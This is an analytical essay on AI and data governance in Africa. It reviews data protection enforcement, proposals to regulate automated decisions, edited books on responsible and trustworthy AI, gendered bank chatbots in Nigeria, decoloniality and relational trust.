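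By March 2024, 38 of Africa's 55 countries had data protection laws, according to *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025). All 20 laws in the study require a dedicated authority and provide for financial and criminal penalties. Only 65% allow the people affected to bring their own legal claims. Under the other laws, they depend heavily on the regulator.

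Nigeria fined Meta $220 million, whereas other penalties in Africa average less than $1 million. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* reports that in July 2025 Nigeria's data protection commission fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 766 million naira, about $500,000, for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing. Fines on companies do not show that a regulator can control the state. Raji and colleagues also mention reports that someone had sold personal data held by Nigeria's identity commission without authorisation. The government first denied this, then began an investigation. Its outcome matters more than a fine on a broadcaster to people who had no choice about enrolling.

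Governments are also using data protection law to regulate AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* describes proposals in several countries. Angola's draft revision of its 2011 law would let people demand an explanation of an AI system's decision, challenge the decision and ask for human involvement. It also has specific rules for credit scoring. Ghana's 2025 bill would require automated decisions to be explainable and open to challenge, and would give people ownership of their personal data. In Nigeria, one bill would require app developers to register with the data protection commission and assess their privacy risks every year. Another would require social media companies to open offices in the country. Civil society groups have criticised this requirement as going beyond the purpose of data protection law.

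This approach lets governments act without waiting for a separate AI law, but it covers only systems that process personal data. It could help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but not a farmer misled by a forecast based entirely on weather records. Kenya is considering broader rules in an AI bill introduced in its Senate in February 2026. Data protection regulators would also have to examine complex software, and many still lack staff and experience. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum's work in Africa, told TechCabal that the "institutional maturity" of most of these regulators was "still quite young".

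## Responsible and trustworthy AI in Africa

Data protection law leaves open whose idea of fairness or privacy an AI system should follow. Akintoye and her co-editors addressed this question in two books, one on responsible AI and one on trustworthy AI. In the first, Eke and colleagues use responsible AI to mean AI that obeys the law, meets ethical standards and is sensitive to the society that uses it.

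### The argument of the 2023 book

In their introduction to the 2023 book, Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye argue that culture shapes what people mean by words such as fairness, privacy and trust, so a principle written in one place may mean something else in another. They note that none of the 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in a 2019 review came from Africa or addressed African settings. Yet Africa has moral traditions that could inform such guidelines. They conclude that a global debate without African perspectives amounts to epistemic injustice, which means unfairly discounting people as sources of knowledge.

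The claim about culture is plausible, but the editors do little to establish it. They call it "safe to assume" and cite research on how Nordic values influenced Nordic AI policies. The review, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), offers better evidence. It found 11 recurring principles but wide disagreement over what they require. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, but some called on developers to disclose their source code and others called on them to disclose who was responsible for the system. Nearly all the national documents came from richer countries, though, and culture isn't the only reason people disagree about these words. Some of the disagreement followed the type of organisation, with data protection offices and non-profits tending to propose audits and companies preferring technical solutions.

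The claim about the guidelines is nearly right. Organisations in the United States issued 20 of the documents and British ones 14, and Jobin and colleagues found no African country represented except through international bodies. None of the guidelines came from an African country, but some of those bodies, including a UNESCO commission, write for readers everywhere, so it is harder to show that none was meant for Africa. The search may also have missed the AI strategy that Mauritius adopted in 2018, according to Yilma and Wodajo's *Strategy as Governance* (2025). That strategy might have qualified, since the review included a discussion paper on India's national strategy.

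The situation had begun to change before the book came out. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the group that prepared the first draft and also wrote a chapter of the 2023 book. Egypt published a charter for responsible AI in 2023, and the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024.

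The editors' argument is weakest where it moves from absence to injustice. Epistemic injustice requires that someone has unfairly discounted African thinkers, and a count of documents cannot show that. The editors say that the reasons for the absence are "not the focus here", although they mention shortages of money and AI specialists elsewhere in the introduction. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh says the neglect is probably due to Western biases and stereotypes about Africa, which would supply the missing step if that were established. The editors could reach much the same conclusion without this step, because people who have to live with a rule should have a say in it, whatever kept them out of the discussion.

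The introduction's requirements are easier to meet because it discusses narrow AI, meaning systems that each perform a specific task. A Nigerian bank can choose the name and manner of its own chatbot, but it has much less influence over a general-purpose model that a foreign company has trained for users around the world.

### Chatbots in Nigerian banks

In a chapter of the 2023 book, Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye studied the chatbots that Nigerian banks use to answer questions and handle simple transactions. They looked at the websites and social media of all 22 commercial banks on the central bank's list, along with news reports and blogs. By December 2021, ten of the banks had introduced a chatbot, and two of them had dropped theirs.

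They used three cues to decide whether a bot was male, female or neutral: its name, its avatar (the picture that represents it) and other descriptions, such as a bank calling it "she". The names alone showed no strong pattern, as three were female, one was male and six were neutral. But seven of the avatars had the make-up, hairstyles and clothes of Nigerian women. One was a man, and the other two bots had a robot or no picture. The authors concluded that 70% of the bots were female. The only male bot was Leo, at United Bank for Africa.

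The chapter's totals are inconsistent. Its table marks six bots as female, because it lists Ecobank's Rafiki as neutral despite the female picture, and one passage wrongly includes Leo's bank among those with female bots. Female bots are the majority on either count, but with only ten bots, reclassifying one changes the result by ten percentage points.

The authors worry that these bots encourage customers to expect women to be polite, obliging and always available. First City Monument Bank introduced its bot, Temi, with the promise "I'll always have time for you any time of the day". Sterling Bank advertised that Kiki would never ignore a message. The authors suggest that this is partly because of who builds such systems, since women make up only 18% of Nigeria's software developers.

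The study covers how banks presented their bots but does not measure the bots' effects on people. The authors did not interview customers or designers, and the banks did not explain in their public statements how they had chosen a gender, so the link to the shortage of female developers is a reasonable guess. Someone else might also read the cues differently, and the authors do not report that a second person checked their classification.

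The study also complicates the book's argument about culture, because adapting AI to a society can reproduce that society's prejudices. Temi has a Yoruba name, Access Bank's bot Tamada has a partly Igbo one, and both look like Nigerian women. The authors object to both bots even though the designers had adapted them to Nigerian society. They also acknowledge that the preference for female bots is not unique to Nigeria, citing an analysis of 1,375 chatbots that found the same pattern.

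They recommend guidelines for gender-equal design and female bots in roles where women are scarce. They also ask whether banks need chatbots at all in a country where unemployment had reached 33.3% by the end of 2020. Bank employment had fallen from 103,610 to 95,026 in a year, though the chapter has no evidence that chatbots caused this. They suggest that hiring and training more staff might improve customer service more than chatbots would.

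### Strategies without laws

Akintoye and three regular collaborators moved from individual systems to governments in a conference paper, *Responsible AI, SDGs, and AI Governance in Africa* (Wakunuma, Ogoh and colleagues, 2022). They claim that AI development is clearly linked to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on matters such as poverty, health and education. They used the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and the Oxford AI Readiness Index, which track national AI policy, and found that African countries had fallen behind others in the Global South in setting up ways to govern AI, which could make the goals harder to reach.

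Trackers like these are better at showing which policies exist than whether anyone follows them. This difference matters more now that African governments have published more strategies. Close to a dozen countries have one, so they have partly caught up in publishing plans, but not yet in passing enforceable rules. In 2025 Yilma and Wodajo could find proposed AI legislation only in Morocco and Ethiopia, though Kenya has since introduced a bill. Yilma and Wodajo also doubt that the African Union wrote its strategy mainly to govern AI on the continent. The union's leaders wanted a common position for negotiations on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, and the head of its commission described the strategy as one of two "advocacy instruments".

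### From responsible to trustworthy AI

The 2025 book is a response to the European Union's approach. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- people's freedom to make their own decisions, with human supervision of the system
- reliable and safe technology
- protection of privacy and proper management of data
- openness about how the system works
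- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the system and its effects

Eke and colleagues doubt that African countries can apply this list unchanged, though they do not reject it. They worry about the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy European rules. They saw this with the GDPR and expect it again with the EU's AI Act of 2024.

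They describe responsible AI as the theory and trustworthy AI as the practice. Responsible AI defines the duties of the people who design, build and use a system, and trustworthy AI is the technical and practical work of carrying out those duties so that people can trust the result. The distinction is hard to maintain because the European group's requirements for trustworthy AI, that it be lawful, ethical and robust and take account of its social environment, are very close to the 2023 book's definition of responsible AI.

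The editors also tend not to distinguish between being trusted and deserving trust, a distinction that mattered for Britain's contact tracing app. For example, they suggest that aligning AI with spiritual or ancestral values may make communities more willing to accept it. That may be true, but a system can respect those values and still give wrong medical advice.

Their evidence for a distinctively African idea of trust includes a table of nine words from African languages, with meanings such as dependence, hope, faith and confidence. The English word "trust" has a similar range of meanings, so the table is weak evidence. They also expect Africans to put collective privacy ahead of individual privacy. The Nigerian identity study gives some reason to doubt this, since privacy and security was the most common concern there, although nobody asked respondents to choose between collective and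 individual privacy.

### Decoloniality as a further requirement

In the closing chapter, the four editors propose adding decoloniality to the requirements for trustworthy AI in Africa. Decoloniality is the effort to identify and undo power relations and ways of thinking left by colonial rule. The editors compare decolonisation to making a stranger leave the house, and decoloniality to cleaning and repairing it afterwards.

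They find colonial patterns at several stages of making AI. Companies based in richer countries collect data from African users, often without adequate consent, and keep the profits. African lives are poorly represented in the data, and facial recognition makes more mistakes with darker skin. Low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya label data for foreign firms. The hardware needs minerals such as cobalt, which people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, including children, mine in dangerous conditions.

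The European expert group's list already covers some of these concerns. Biased facial recognition breaches its fairness requirement, and taking data without consent breaches its privacy requirement. The editors mainly add economic questions about who owns the data, who does the work and who gets the money. The list has no separate heading for these questions, which is the strongest reason for a further requirement.

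The table simplifies six questions that the editors ask developers. The editors do not specify what evidence would settle each one, so the second column suggests what an auditor could ask for.

| Question for the developer | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Did you consider local languages, beliefs and cultural values? | Test results in each language; beliefs and values are much harder to test |
| Did you consider using local data, and do local people or institutions own and control the data? | Consent forms, contracts and the location of the servers |
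| Did you use local experts or, if there were none, help to train some? | Staff and training records |
| If you use local natural resources, do you share the profits fairly? | Supply contracts and payments |
| Did the community take part in developing and deploying the system? | Records of meetings and of what changed afterwards |
| Do you pay local experts and workers fairly? | Pay records compared with local wages |

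A company that wants to advise farmers on when to plant would have to make its app work in the farmers' own languages and learn how they already make the decision. It would also have to agree with them on who owns the data from their fields, and properly pay the people who label its crop photographs. All of that is feasible, but a small company probably could not trace the cobalt in the servers it rents. The editors do not say how far along the supply chain its responsibility extends.

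Ownership is also difficult. The editors acknowledge that African companies rely heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing and storage. A start-up in Lagos that rents space on a foreign server could therefore do worse on data control than a wealthy foreign company that can afford a data centre in Nigeria. Local control does not guarantee good treatment either. Keeping records in Nigeria would not reassure Nigerians who distrust their government with their identity data.

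The editors suggest checking compliance through impact assessments, outside audits, measures of diversity, certification and community feedback. They admit that measuring diversity could become a "tick box exercise". The wording of some of the six questions makes this more likely, because a developer can truthfully say that it "considered" local values even if it then ignored them. The questions also have no pass mark, so an auditor would need to know how much local data is enough, what counts as fair pay and what happens if a system does well on one question and badly on another. Until someone settles these points, the questions are more useful for planning a project than for certifying one.

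### Whose African values?

Africa has more than fifty countries and, by Coeckelbergh's estimate, between 1,500 and 2,000 languages, so any list of African values is open to the objection that it describes only some Africans. Coeckelbergh writes in his foreword that "African ethics is not one thing" and wants AI ethics to engage with particular communities and places. In the foreword to the 2025 book, Stahl warns that a system that works in Cairo may not work in Lagos or Johannesburg, and that one that succeeds among subsistence farmers may not succeed in a city. He asks researchers to explain why they have drawn a boundary around Africa.

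In the 2023 introduction, the editors accept that African societies are not "monolithic", but say that African people share values which different communities describe in different yet similar ways. Two years later they gave examples of these communal values: Ubuntu in South Africa, ujamaa in Swahili and umunna among the Igbo of Nigeria. These examples show that similar ideas exist in places far apart, but not that the whole continent shares them. Neither the examples nor the table of words for trust includes anything from Arabic or the Berber languages of North Africa.

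The objection counts strongly against a fixed list of African values but much less against a duty to consult the people a system will affect. Most of the six questions are about local languages, data and workers, so the answers can differ between Cairo and Lagos. Consultation has its own problem, because people within a community disagree. A bank that asked its customers might learn that they like a patient, obliging female chatbot, and the women who object could be outvoted. Developers would still need some standard, such as equal treatment, that local approval cannot override. Coeckelbergh allows for such a standard by treating ethics as partly universal and citing human rights.

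### Trust as a moral relationship

More recently, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) have questioned whether a list of requirements can produce trust at all. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, they argue that trust is a moral relationship between people, which AI can affect but developers cannot build into it. Trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to them and expecting honesty and goodwill in return. A company can pass an audit without earning that trust, and people who have experienced discrimination or surveillance may have good reason to withhold it from a system that complies with every rule.

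Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, which holds that people become who they are through their relationships with others. They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means explaining openly why a system works as it does and what values it reflects. They apply these at each stage of ordinary software development instead of creating a separate framework. In one example, a team builds a tool to help doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists help define the problem, choose the data and agree what would count as success, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After release, the team keeps checking the tool and can return to an earlier version if an update makes it worse.

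This gives developers clearer instructions than the decoloniality chapter, although the antibiotic tool is an illustration, not a trial. It also deals better with the difference between being trusted and deserving trust, because developers must keep answering to the same people after the system is in use. But Amugongo and colleagues describe relational trust as universally applicable, so the objection about variety applies again. They also want communities to vet systems and give collective consent as well as individual consent, so they too need a way to protect people who disagree with the majority.

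The two approaches address different problems. None of the four principles directly concerns who owns a system or profits from it. The antibiotic team could hold every workshop, explain every choice and win the trust of a hospital in Lagos while a foreign company kept the patients' data and all the income. Asking the editors' questions about ownership and pay would reveal that arrangement.
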